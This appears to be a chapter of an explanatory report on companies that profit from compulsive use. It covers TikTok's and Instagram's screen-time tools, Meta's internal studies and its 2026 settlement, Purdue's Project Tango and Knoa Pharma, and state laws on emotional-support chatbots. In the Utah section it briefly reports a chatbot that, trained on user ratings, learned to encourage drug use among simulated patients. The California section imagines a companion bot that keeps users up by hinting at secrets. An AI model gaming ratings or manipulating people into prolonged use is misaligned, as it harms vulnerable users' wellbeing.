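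*App-based skills training to reduce problem drinking among adult internet help-seekers* summarises trials in which digital programmes reduced drinking slightly compared with little or no treatment. Apps with extra features did not do much better than plain educational material. These trials did not test Drinkaware's tools, so they cannot show that its tools work. They do suggest that a person who uses a poor app instead of a good one usually loses only a modest benefit, though the total loss across millions of users could be large.

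The evidence that Drink Free Days helped anyone is even weaker. In the survey of local health officials, 29% thought it would help people change their drinking, 21% thought it would not and 33% were unsure. That survey recorded opinions, and Drinkaware's own survey measured what people thought of Drinkaware.

Drinkaware has enough visitors to test its calculator against one from the National Health Service. It could randomly assign half of them to each, then ask both groups a few months later how much they were drinking. Independent researchers could run the trial, as they did at Norsk Tipping.

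## Screen-time limits and wellbeing tools at TikTok and Meta

TikTok, Instagram and Facebook earn most of their revenue from advertising, so they lose money when users spend less time on them. All three also offer tools for limiting that time. TikTok and Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, build these tools themselves, whereas Drinkaware's donors do not write its calculators. The two companies also hold the records that show whether the tools work, some of which have become public through lawsuits.

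### TikTok's 60-minute limit

In March 2023 TikTok announced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18. The limit works as a prompt, like ChatGPT's break reminders. Users who reach it must enter a passcode to keep watching, and those aged 13 or over can enter it themselves or turn the limit off.

Kentucky was one of more than a dozen states that sued TikTok in October 2024. Its lawyers redacted the passages of their complaint that drew on internal documents, but the redactions were faulty and reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could read the text. The station published its report with NPR, and OPB carried it as *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). According to the documents, TikTok tested its screen-time limit and found that teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or by 1.4%.

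ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that, according to the complaint, TikTok chose three measures of success for its screen-time limit. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and none was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. The complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the limit cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) attributes the phrase about public trust to a project manager, who also said that reducing time spent was not the goal. An executive thought TikTok's separate "take a break" videos made a good talking point with policymakers, but doubted that they worked very well.

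TikTok replied that the complaint took outdated documents out of context and picked misleading quotations. It also listed the default time limit among the safeguards it had introduced voluntarily.

Some of this defence is reasonable. The attorney general chose the passages, companies routinely check that a new feature does not upset their other measures, and planning to revisit a design does not commit a company to weakening it. But TikTok had a threshold for reducing use too much and apparently none for reducing it too little. Kentucky alleges that the company did not try to make the limit work better after the test showed almost no effect.

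The measure of success matters more than the existence of the tool because it determines what the staff do next. A company could launch the same limit to raise public trust or to cut teenagers' use. If the goal is trust, the staff have finished once newspapers report the limit, whereas staff trying to cut use would respond to a fall of 1.5 minutes by testing a longer delay, or a passcode that only a parent knows.

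A time limit can also help some teenagers a lot even when its average effect is small. An average fall of 1.5 minutes could mean that every teenager stopped slightly sooner, or that one in 20 stopped half an hour sooner and the rest ignored the prompt. In the second case the limit would be worth keeping, and a company that wanted to reduce compulsive use would try to identify the teenagers it helped.

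### Experiments on limits and delays

Independent experiments have found that some time limits work. If none did, TikTok's poor result would be little evidence of its intentions. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) studied about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen group could set daily limits for individual apps, and the limits took effect the next day. Depending on the version, people who reached a limit could postpone it at once, postpone it after a wait, or not postpone it at all.

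Although setting limits was optional, this group used social media, YouTube and web browsers for 22 fewer minutes a day over 12 weeks than it otherwise would have, a reduction of 16%. The researchers also paid some participants to use these apps less for three weeks. They kept using them less after the payments stopped, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. Using both results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that companies earn a good deal from time that people would rather not have spent.

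A short delay before an app opens can help too. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) studied an app that makes people wait for a breath when they tap on Instagram, for example, and then asks whether they still want to open it. Over six weeks, 280 users backed out 36% of the time, and by the end they tried to open the apps 37% less often than in the first week. There was no comparison group, so some of them might have cut back anyway. In a follow-up experiment, giving people the option not to open the app had the strongest effect, while a message asking them to reflect did little.

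Cutting down on social media may also improve how people feel. For *No More FOMO* (2018), Hunt, Marx and colleagues studied 143 American students and asked some of them to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each per day. After three weeks, these students were less lonely and less depressed than those who had carried on as usual. The sample was small, and the students knew which group they were in.

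Adults who join a study or install an app like one sec are often already interested in cutting down, whereas TikTok applied its prompt to teenagers who had not asked for it. The gap between 16% and 1.4% is therefore not a fair measure of TikTok's effort, and a well-meaning company could easily have got the same result from its first version. What TikTok chose to measure is better evidence of its intent, as is the fact that it apparently stopped at that version even though more effective designs were already public.

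### Instagram's reminders and Teen Accounts

In December 2021, Instagram introduced Take a Break, an optional reminder that users could set to appear after 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Meta reported that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. In February 2022, TechCrunch reported that Instagram had raised the minimum for newly set daily time limits from 10 minutes to 30.

In September 2024 Instagram began moving teenagers into Teen Accounts, which are private by default and restrict who can message the user. The accounts remind teenagers to leave the app after 60 minutes a day and mute notifications overnight. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. The following April, Meta announced that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default protections.

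These figures, and one that TikTok published when it announced its limit, have the same weakness.

| Measure | Reported result | Could it look good if teenagers used the app just as much? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of TikTok's screen-time tools after a prompt to try them | +234% | Yes |
| Teenagers who kept Take a Break switched on | Over 90% | Yes |
| Users aged 13 to 15 who kept the Teen Account defaults | 97% | Yes |
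| Minutes a day on TikTok with the 60-minute limit | 108.5, then 107 | No |

The companies announced the first three results themselves. The fourth came out because of faulty redaction in a lawsuit.

A teenager may keep a reminder on because it helps, or because dismissing it is easier than turning it off. A company needs figures on both adoption and use to tell whether people have changed their habits or only accepted the tool.

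### The 2025 test of Instagram's safety tools

Arturo Béjar, who ran Facebook's Protect and Care team before becoming a whistleblower, created test Teen Accounts in March 2025 to try out the protections Instagram had announced. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, worked with him to verify the results in June and July, according to Fairplay, one of the campaign groups behind the project.

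Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) reports tests of 47 of Meta's safety tools. The testers judged 30 (64%) to be ineffective, easy to get around or no longer available. Another nine reduced harm but had limitations, and eight worked as Meta described. Most of the tools deal with strangers, bullying or harmful content, and only a few deal with screen time.

Béjar and the campaigners accused Meta of failing to take real steps and "opting instead for splashy headlines." Kentucky makes a similar allegation about TikTok. Meta responded that they had misrepresented its efforts and misstated how its tools work, according to the Associated Press story in The Independent. Meta also said that teenagers placed in Teen Accounts had seen less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

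That reply cites outcomes, which are a better defence than adoption figures. Less time at night is what a tool against compulsive use should achieve, but outsiders would need to know how large the reduction was and which teenagers Meta compared. Béjar's test shows whether a protection works when someone tries it, but a handful of test accounts cannot show how often real teenagers come to harm. Fairplay campaigns for stricter laws, so it has its own interest in the result, though academics were brought in partly to check the findings.

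Child safety features fail on other platforms as well as Instagram. Researchers at New York University audited 86 such features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and found 51 broken, hard to find or missing, according to NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds*.

### Meta's research on its own users

Meta has also studied compulsive use. For *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), three of its researchers surveyed about 20,000 American users. They counted use as problematic if people said that it harmed their lives and that they had trouble controlling it, which is close to the definition of compulsive use. They estimated that at most 3.1% of American users had this problem.

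Lawyers for school districts and other plaintiffs alleged in a court filing, which Time described in November 2025, that Meta's 2018 survey of 20,000 users had also put 55% in a category of "mild" problems, and that the company had published only the severe cases. Both figures could be accurate, because the result depends on where the company puts the threshold, as with Kindred's revenue from high-risk gamblers. A category that covers more than half of all users probably includes many people who merely wish they scrolled less.

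The same filing described a 2020 study that Meta ran with the survey company Nielsen under the name Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the plaintiffs, Meta called off further work and blamed the results on negative media coverage. Meta told Reuters that it had stopped because the method was flawed. It said the wider allegations used selected quotations to mislead, and pointed to Teen Accounts as evidence of real changes.

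Meta's objection to the method is plausible, since people who know they have given up Facebook may report feeling better because they expect to. But the objection does not explain why Meta would drop the question instead of running a better study. Meta cooperated with academics on a much larger experiment that same year. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues compared people who left a platform for six weeks before the US election with those who left for one week. The study covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The longer break improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users.

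These average benefits are small, and the participants were adults. Brian Schwalb, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., said in a statement quoted by News From The States that Meta's internal research had confirmed that its platforms were addictive and harmful. The survey and the two experiments support the narrower conclusion that a small share of users report losing control in ways that damage their lives, and that the average user feels slightly better after a break.

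### What the Los Angeles jury decided

Thousands of people and school districts have sued social media companies over addictive design. Courts chose a few of these cases as bellwether trials, which let both sides see how juries respond to their arguments. The plaintiff in the first was a 20-year-old Californian known as K.G.M., according to Fortune's *Big Tech's tobacco or opioid moment* (2026). She sued Meta, Google's YouTube, TikTok and Snap, but TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, according to Associated Press' *Lawyers in landmark social media addiction trial make final appeals* (2026).

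*Plaintiff Rests, Defense Begins Presenting Evidence in Social Media Addiction Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that jurors heard from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, and a YouTube vice president, as well as addiction experts and whistleblowers. According to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg testimony looms in social media addiction trial* (2026), jurors had to consider whether Instagram and YouTube had defective designs that addicted minors, and whether those designs contributed substantially to the harm K.G.M. said she had suffered.

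Neither question was about whether the companies' wellbeing tools worked, but such tools can still matter as evidence. A company can cite break reminders to show that it took reasonable care. If its own tests showed that the reminders hardly changed anything, they could instead count against the company by showing that it knew of the problem and left it unsolved. Because TikTok settled, this jury did not have to decide whether the app's 60-minute limit was a reasonable precaution.

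In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded K.G.M. $6 million (ABA Journal, 2026). Meta's share was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million. Meta responded that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" and that it remained confident in its record of protecting them (ABC7, *Teen safety updates coming to Facebook, Instagram, Messenger*, 2026). Google also disagreed with the verdict.

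A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties. The state had sued under its law against unfair business practices over the safety of children on Meta's platforms. A company's public claims about its safety tools matter more directly in such a case, because a misleading claim can itself break the law.

Meta and YouTube are both challenging the Los Angeles verdict (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026). In June the judge refused to overturn it (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, without yet setting out its arguments (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

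One verdict about one young woman does not establish that these platforms harm teenagers in general, and other juries may disagree. The next California test case concerned a young man known as R.K.C., who says addiction to the platforms caused him anxiety, depression and a distorted view of his body (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Social Media's Addictive Features on Trial*). Jury selection began in Los Angeles on 28 October in a case that two plaintiffs brought against Meta and Snap over features such as endless scrolling (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media*).

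### Meta's settlement with the states

Attorneys general from across the country sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it designed Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use and lied about their safety. A trial of four states' claims began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. The states were seeking roughly $200 billion, according to AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general eight days after the trial began, before the jury reached a verdict. Meta denied the allegations (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

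Meta will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. It also agreed to much stronger time limits than those it had chosen for itself. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a block on use between midnight and 6 am, which only a parent can lift
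- no notifications at night or during school hours, by default
- no counts of likes or reactions
- the option of a feed that is not personalised

The first two differ from the old reminders because a teenager cannot dismiss them. A two-hour limit is still generous. The average teenager in TikTok's test watched for 107 minutes a day and would not have reached it, so it should mainly affect the heaviest users, who are also the most likely to have a problem. Some teenagers will get around it by giving a false age, so the settlement requires Meta to detect users under 18.

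Teenagers can also switch to another app. Meta (2026) publicly called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, arguing that the protections will only be truly effective if they do. The argument is sound, and it also suits Meta's business, because Meta would lose fewer teenagers to those rivals if they joined. If they adopt similar terms, however, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and its night block runs from 10 pm to 7 am. Meta would also pay more, since about $5.3 billion of the settlement, or 30%, depends on what the two rivals do, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

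The independent auditor may be the settlement's most important term for the conflict of interest, because Meta will no longer be the only judge of its own tools. The auditor will assess how well the features work and can take concerns to the attorneys general. The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) argues that without independent verification, a redesign can become another form of marketing. It estimates the payment at roughly 1% of Meta's expected revenue over the ten years, so the money alone gives Meta little reason to change its products.

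The judge approved the agreement on the day Meta announced it. That gave Meta six months, until late February 2027, to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The auditor could then learn most by tracking how long teenagers spend on Instagram and Facebook, how many parents lift the limits, and whether teenagers move the lost time to other apps. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), so juries may still have to decide how much credit a company deserves for a tool it knew did very little.

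## Purdue Pharma's plan to sell both opioids and addiction treatment

Gambling operators and social media companies lose revenue when their own tools persuade people to cut back. In 2014 Purdue Pharma, the American maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, considered a plan to earn money from treatment as well, by selling drugs for opioid addiction. The plan, called Project Tango, never went ahead. Knoa Pharma, which replaced Purdue in May 2026, supplies both opioid painkillers and drugs for opioid addiction, but under terms that limit who can profit from them.

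### What the states alleged

Most of what the public knows about Project Tango comes from lawsuits that US states brought against Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family. The states' lawyers quoted internal documents, but they chose the quotations and added their own descriptions.

The State of Delaware's *Complaint* (2019) alleges that Kathe Sackler, a board member, joined a confidential call about the plan in September 2014. Purdue's head of business development sent her a presentation that described addiction treatment as "a good fit and next natural step for Purdue" and people with addictions as an "attractive market" with a large unmet need. A second presentation that month noted that opioid addiction, excluding heroin, had grown by about 20% a year from 2000 to 2010, a rate that increases the number of cases about sixfold in a decade.

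The second presentation also stated that pain treatment and addiction "are naturally linked", and illustrated this with a funnel. Nonprofit Quarterly, drawing on New York's lawsuit, describes the funnel's wide end as labelled "pain treatment" and its narrow end as labelled "opioid addiction treatment". Businesses often use funnels to show how a large group narrows to a product's customers, and here the large group was the market Purdue already served.

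CNN's *Purdue Pharma sought secret plan to become 'end-to-end pain provider,' lawsuit alleges* reports that Massachusetts described what seems to be the same picture as "a dark hole" that a patient could fall into. That description is the lawyers' interpretation. The phrase "end-to-end pain provider" also comes from the state's lawsuit, and means a company that would sell both opioids and treatment for opioid addiction.

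Delaware alleges that Purdue considered three versions of the plan.

| Date | Proposal | How far it went, according to Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | A joint venture to sell Suboxone, a drug for opioid addiction | Staff presented it to the board, and Purdue dropped it in March |
| June 2016 | Selling Narcan, which reverses overdoses | The Sacklers met to discuss it |
| December 2016 | Buying a company that treated addiction with implantable drug pumps | Three of the Sacklers discussed it on a call with staff |

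In the first version of the plan, staff allegedly told the board that 40 to 60% of patients who bought Suboxone would relapse and need it again. In the second, the Sacklers allegedly called Narcan a "complementary" product and identified patients on Purdue's own opioids as the target market. Supplying an antidote to people who take strong opioids makes medical sense, so this version could have saved lives as well as made money.

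Richard Sackler, a former president of Purdue, also applied for a patent on an addiction treatment in 2007 and received it in January 2018. State of Vermont's *Complaint* identifies the drug as a new formulation of buprenorphine, the main ingredient in Suboxone, and alleges that the Sackler family was "poised to profit" from a crisis it had created. American sales of buprenorphine exceeded $2.6 billion in 2017.

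### What Purdue and the Sacklers replied

Purdue Pharma (2019) answered that Massachusetts had made ordinary due diligence look bad. Purdue had considered acquiring a drug that was already on the market but never did. The Sackler family told the Massachusetts court that an outside investment firm had pitched the idea (Mulvihill and Durkin Richer, 2019, *Family behind OxyContin calls Massachusetts opioid suit false, misleading*). The family also accused the state of quoting selectively to make it seem that the directors had micromanaged Purdue's marketing.

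These replies are consistent with Delaware's account that Purdue dropped the Suboxone venture. But owning both products would still have created a conflict of interest, regardless of who suggested the venture or developed the drug. An outside pitch also would not explain why, according to Delaware, Purdue returned to the idea twice in 2016.

The bankruptcy settlement ended the states' lawsuits before a trial could test these claims. Other misconduct is better established because Purdue admitted it. In a 2020 deal with the Justice Department, the company acknowledged paying doctors through a speakers programme to prescribe its drugs. It also admitted falsely telling the government that it had an effective programme to keep the drugs off the black market. These admissions, listed in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (Mulvihill, 2026), do not include Project Tango.

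Delaware News (2026) reports that Purdue and the Sacklers have agreed to publish more than 30 million documents about the opioid business, which may eventually allow outsiders to check the competing accounts.

### How selling the treatment weakens prevention

A painkiller company has some commercial reasons to prevent addiction, even though addicted patients may buy more of its drugs. Addiction leads to lawsuits, bad publicity and tighter rules on prescribing. If the company also sells treatment, each newly addicted patient is a potential customer, and revenue from treatment can offset part of the financial losses.

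A hypothetical company could prevent 1,000 cases of addiction a year with a precaution such as advising doctors to prescribe for shorter periods. The precaution would cost it $3 million, mostly in lost sales, while each case of addiction costs it $5,000 in legal claims and other damage. Suppose the company also sold treatment to 40% of the people who became addicted, at a profit of $4,000 a course, and half of those patients relapsed and bought a second course. Each case would then bring in an average of $2,400 in treatment profit.

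| Effect of preventing 1,000 cases | Sells painkillers only | Sells painkillers and treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and other costs avoided | +$5.0 million | +$5.0 million |
| Cost of the precaution | –$3.0 million | –$3.0 million |
| Treatment profit lost | – | –$2.4 million |
| Total | +$2.0 million | –$0.4 million |

The precaution no longer pays for itself at the second company, so a manager could reject it on cost without anyone there wanting patients to become addicted. The manager may not even think about the treatment business.

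The precaution would still be worth taking if no patient needed a second course of treatment, because the company would then lose only $1.6 million in treatment profit. This is why the relapse rate that staff allegedly showed the board matters. A doctor would see it as a reason to improve treatment, but a seller could also use it to forecast repeat sales.

There is still a reasonable case for letting a painkiller company sell addiction treatment. Vermont itself, in its lawsuit, calls buprenorphine one of the most effective drugs for opioid addiction, and an additional supplier might have lowered the drug's price or reached more patients. Purdue also said in 2019 that its painkillers made up less than 2% of opioid prescriptions. If so, most of its treatment customers would have become addicted to other drugs, and its treatment income would have depended little on how it sold OxyContin.

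That argument has limits. A count of prescriptions doesn't measure how strong they are or how long patients take them. And a company that treats people addicted to any opioid has less reason to support measures that would reduce addiction across the industry.

Most chatbot companies do not charge separately for break reminders or crisis referrals, so they are closer to the gambling operators than to Project Tango. A company would recreate Tango's incentive if it sold a coaching plan to people who could not stop using its chatbot.

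### Knoa Pharma's ownership and restrictions

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019 while facing thousands of lawsuits. The Supreme Court rejected an earlier settlement because it would have protected the Sacklers from claims by people who had not agreed to it. A bankruptcy judge approved a new plan in November 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* (2026) by Davis Polk, Purdue's lawyers. Creditors receive about $7.4 billion, most of it from the Sacklers, who have no stake or role in Purdue's successor, Knoa.

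Knoa Pharma (2026) said at its launch that the nonprofit Knoa Foundation owns all of it, and that nobody on either organisation's board had worked with Purdue. The states chose the company's first directors. Knoa still makes OxyContin, but several terms of the settlement restrict how it can benefit from the drug.

| Term | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit owner, and no duty to maximise profit | Private owners' gains from opioids and from treatment | Knoa's own need for income |
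| No promotion of opioids, no lobbying, and no pay tied to opioid sales | The main ways to increase sales, and the staff's reward for doing so | Income from the OxyContin that doctors still prescribe |
| Addiction medicines and overdose antidotes at or below cost | Profit from people who become addicted | The need to fund these medicines from other income |
| An independent monitor | Knoa's position as the only judge of its own compliance | Decisions that the restrictions do not cover |

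The pricing term does the most to remove the incentive behind Project Tango. Suppose the company in the example lost $500 on each course of treatment instead of earning $4,000. Preventing 1,000 cases would then save it $300,000 instead of costing it $2.4 million in profit, so it would have a financial reason to prevent them.

Before it closed, Purdue had already begun to supply generic Suboxone, an addiction treatment it had once considered selling for profit, at a very low price. In 2024 it provided 2 million tablets for people in prisons and jails at one cent each, or $20,000 in total, according to *Just Say Knoa* (2026), an article from BINJ, a nonprofit newsroom in Boston.

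The rule on pay addresses a different part of the conflict. Delaware alleged that in 2015 the Sacklers voted to judge employees mainly by the volume of opioids the company sold. Under such a system, an employee who acted on worries about addiction would have risked a smaller bonus. Changing the owner alone would not have solved this, since a nonprofit can also pay people to sell more.

Some of the restrictions predate Knoa. Purdue Pharma (2025) stated that it had operated under a voluntary injunction with a court-appointed monitor since 2019. The main changes in 2026 were therefore who owns the business and where its money goes.

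### Who benefits from OxyContin now

After Knoa pays its operating costs, its surplus goes to state and local governments and to the foundation, to spend on reducing the harm from opioids, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan* (2025). If doctors prescribe more OxyContin, there will be more money for treatment and prevention, much as Britain's gambling levy raises more when people lose more.

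Governments have a weaker conflict of interest than the Sacklers had, because they have no continuing role in running Knoa and they pay many of the costs of addiction. Delaware estimated its own costs at $100 million a year or more, so it has far more to gain from preventing addiction than it is likely to receive from Knoa's surplus.

The arrangement works less well if governments use the money to replace their own spending. *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation's Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* (Spears and Pattani, 2026) describes a dispute over whether Washington, D.C., should use opioid settlement money to pay for existing responsibilities. A city that does so frees tax revenue for other purposes, and the settlement money becomes part of its general income. The foundation has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because it wants fewer people to be harmed by opioids but receives money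 from a company that sells them.

The promise to forgo profit is also limited to overdose antidotes and medicines for opioid use disorder. BIO's *Knoa Pharma LLC* (2026) lists a drug, sunobinop, that Knoa is testing for alcohol use disorder and other conditions. Knoa could presumably sell sunobinop at a profit, but this would not recreate the conflict in Project Tango because Knoa does not sell alcohol.

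### Objections to the settlement

Some critics wanted Purdue broken up. BINJ reports that they doubt a business that helped cause the crisis can help manage it under a new name, with many of the same people and relationships. Knoa's first chief executive, Marc Kesselman, had been Purdue's chief legal officer. He led Knoa only temporarily, and the company appointed Michael Goettler to succeed him from 6 July (Knoa Pharma, 2026).

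Breaking up Purdue would have completely separated its painkillers from its addiction treatment. But another company would probably have bought OxyContin, and the buyer's shareholders could have profited from promoting the drug unless the court had attached the same conditions to the sale. Withdrawing OxyContin would have prevented this, but it would also have taken the drug away from patients who depend on it for pain relief.

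BINJ also raises the possibility of a "treatment pharma crisis", in which cheap supplies draw more and more people onto addiction drugs. Watching for overprescribing is reasonable, but a company that sells a drug at or below cost has no financial reason to keep patients on it longer than they need, and the article gives no evidence that this is happening.

At the sentencing in April 2026, many victims objected to the punishment and asked Judge Madeline Cox Arleo to reject Purdue's deal with prosecutors, who had charged only the company. She accepted it but said that "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence".

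The settlement may also be a weak deterrent to other owners. According to Mulvihill, the Sacklers received about $10.7 billion from Purdue between 2008 and 2018 and said that nearly half went to taxes for the business. That leaves a little over $5 billion. They will pay up to $7 billion, but they can spread the payments over 15 years and have had the use of the money in the meantime. If the penalty is roughly as large as the gain, an owner who sees a fair chance of never having to pay can still expect to profit.

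## Laws on chatbots that offer emotional support

The plan that turned Purdue into Knoa limited what the company could earn from addiction treatment. American states have begun to regulate chatbots that offer emotional support, but most of their laws govern the chatbot's answers rather than the company's income. Such a law can make conversations safer without reducing what the company gains from heavy use.

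| Law | In force | Maximum penalty | Direct effect on the company's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, mental health chatbots | 7 May 2025 | $2,500 per violation | Limits advertising and the sale of data |
| Nevada, AI therapy | 1 July 2025 | $15,000 per violation | No sales of AI treatment |
| Illinois, AI therapy | 1 August 2025 | $10,000 per violation | No sales of AI treatment |
| New York, Article 47, AI companions | 5 November 2025 | $15,000 per day | None, apart from fines |
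| California, companion chatbots | 1 January 2026 | Damages of $1,000 per violation, or the actual loss if higher | None, apart from damages |
| New York, Article 48, chatbots and minors | 1 January 2027 | $25,000 per violation | The state can recover profits from violations |

### Bans on AI therapy

Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bans companies from offering AI that is "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Companies also cannot claim or imply that their AI can provide such care, or call it a therapist, counsellor or doctor.

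Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy that a business offers to the public. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and record-keeping, but they cannot let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. They must review any treatment plan it writes.

Both states exempt self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. Illinois also exempts religious counselling and peer support, which should protect fellowships such as Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous.

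The bans stop a chatbot company from openly selling AI treatment in either state to people who overuse its main product, which would have been its version of Project Tango. But the company can still sell a similar conversation as coaching or wellness, as Luka did with Tomo, and it has the same reasons as before to prolong use. The bans may also encourage companies to describe their products more vaguely, because a chatbot that makes no therapeutic claims is more likely to fall outside the bans.

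Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the law could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. This is a fair criticism of how the law works, because neither state makes an exception for a chatbot that does well in clinical trials.

### Utah's limits on advertising and data

Utah allows mental health chatbots but restricts how companies can profit from what people tell the chatbots. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), a company may not sell users' messages or identifiable health information to third parties or share them with third parties. It may give health information to a user's doctor with consent, to their health insurer on request, or to contractors who help run the chatbot and follow federal privacy rules.

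The company also cannot use a user's messages to choose or tailor advertisements. It must label any advertisement in the conversation and disclose its ties to the advertiser. These rules remove one way to profit from distress, because the company cannot charge advertisers more to reach a user by telling them that the user is anxious.

The law has two gaps. First, it lets a company use a conversation to decide whether to advertise its own chatbot, so the company could offer its premium plan to someone who had just described a panic attack, as long as it did not tailor the offer. Second, although the law stops companies from selling conversations, it does not stop them from training their own models on users' ratings. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to encourage drug use among simulated patients through this kind of training.

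Utah also gives companies an optional defence against claims that they broke the state's professional licensing law. To use the defence, a company must file a written policy with the state and follow it. The policy must describe how the company involves licensed therapists, tests the chatbot's risks against those of human therapy, and "prioritizes user mental health and safety over engagement metrics or profit".

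No other law in the table refers to the conflict of interest so directly. Suppose a company's own test showed that a break reminder reduced both distress and daily use, and managers dropped the reminder because it reduced use. A court that saw records of the test and the decision could find that the company had broken its policy and lost its defence. But someone would first have to sue and obtain the records. The law does not require the state to approve the policy, and a company that never files one loses only the defence.

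### Crisis protocols in New York and California

New York passed the first rules specifically for chatbots, according to JCOTS. New York Legislature's *Section 1701* (2025) requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The companion must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. WSHU (2025) reports that fines for violations will help pay for suicide prevention.

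New York Legislature's *Section 1703* allows only the attorney general to bring a case. A company that broke the law every day for a year would owe at most about $5.5 million, which could ruin a small companion app but would hardly affect OpenAI.

The California Legislature followed with *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243. It requires companies to adopt and publish a similar crisis protocol. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual images. People injured because a company broke the law can sue for damages and legal fees.

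Because SB 243 lets users sue, enforcement does not depend on whether the attorney general has time to act. But users can sue only over violations of the law, which has no rule against prolonging use. If a companion chatbot kept someone up every night by hinting at a secret each time they said goodbye, that person would need to rely on a different law.

BillTrack50's *Companion chatbots* (2025) summarises an earlier draft of the law, which would have banned unpredictable rewards that might encourage excessive engagement. Slot machines use such rewards, paying out at irregular intervals so that any play might win. The final law has no such ban. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after legislators made other changes at the industry's request, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

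From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. A large number could mean that a chatbot detects distress well or that many of its users are distressed. To tell the difference, the office would need to know how many users expressed suicidal thoughts and how many of them received a referral. The law limits the reports to the number of referrals and the company's protocols, so they will not include these figures or how long people spent talking to the chatbot.

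### How general-purpose assistants can escape the rules

Most people who seek emotional support from AI use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, so a law's definitions can matter more than its penalties.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion, for Article 47, as a system designed to simulate a human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers ChatGPT. How people use ChatGPT would be weak evidence against that argument, because the exclusion depends on how the company designs and markets it.

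California's definition depends more on what a chatbot can do, covering any system that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts productivity tools only if people use them for nothing else. ChatGPT therefore seems to fall under SB 243, although JCOTS notes that some analysts think the long list of exemptions could exclude mainstream chatbots.

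### A gambling relapse on the Nevada border

Suppose a man from Wendover, Utah, has gone four months without gambling and then loses $600 at a casino just across the state line in West Wendover, Nevada. That night in his hotel room, he asks ChatGPT for help, and he continues the conversation at home the next day.

Nevada's law applies at the hotel. It lists counselling for gambling addiction as professional mental health care, so a person would need a licence to provide it. But its ban on AI providing such care covers only AI that a company has specifically programmed to do so. OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a general assistant and says its health features are not for diagnosis or treatment. ChatGPT would probably not count as programmed for gambling counselling, even if a prosecutor pointed out that clinicians helped train its answers to people in distress.

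ChatGPT might also tell the man that it could act as his counsellor. OpenAI would break Nevada's law only if it had knowingly caused or programmed ChatGPT to make such claims, so a single unexpected answer would probably not violate it. A specialist chatbot for gambling recovery would be much more likely to break the law, even if it gave better advice.

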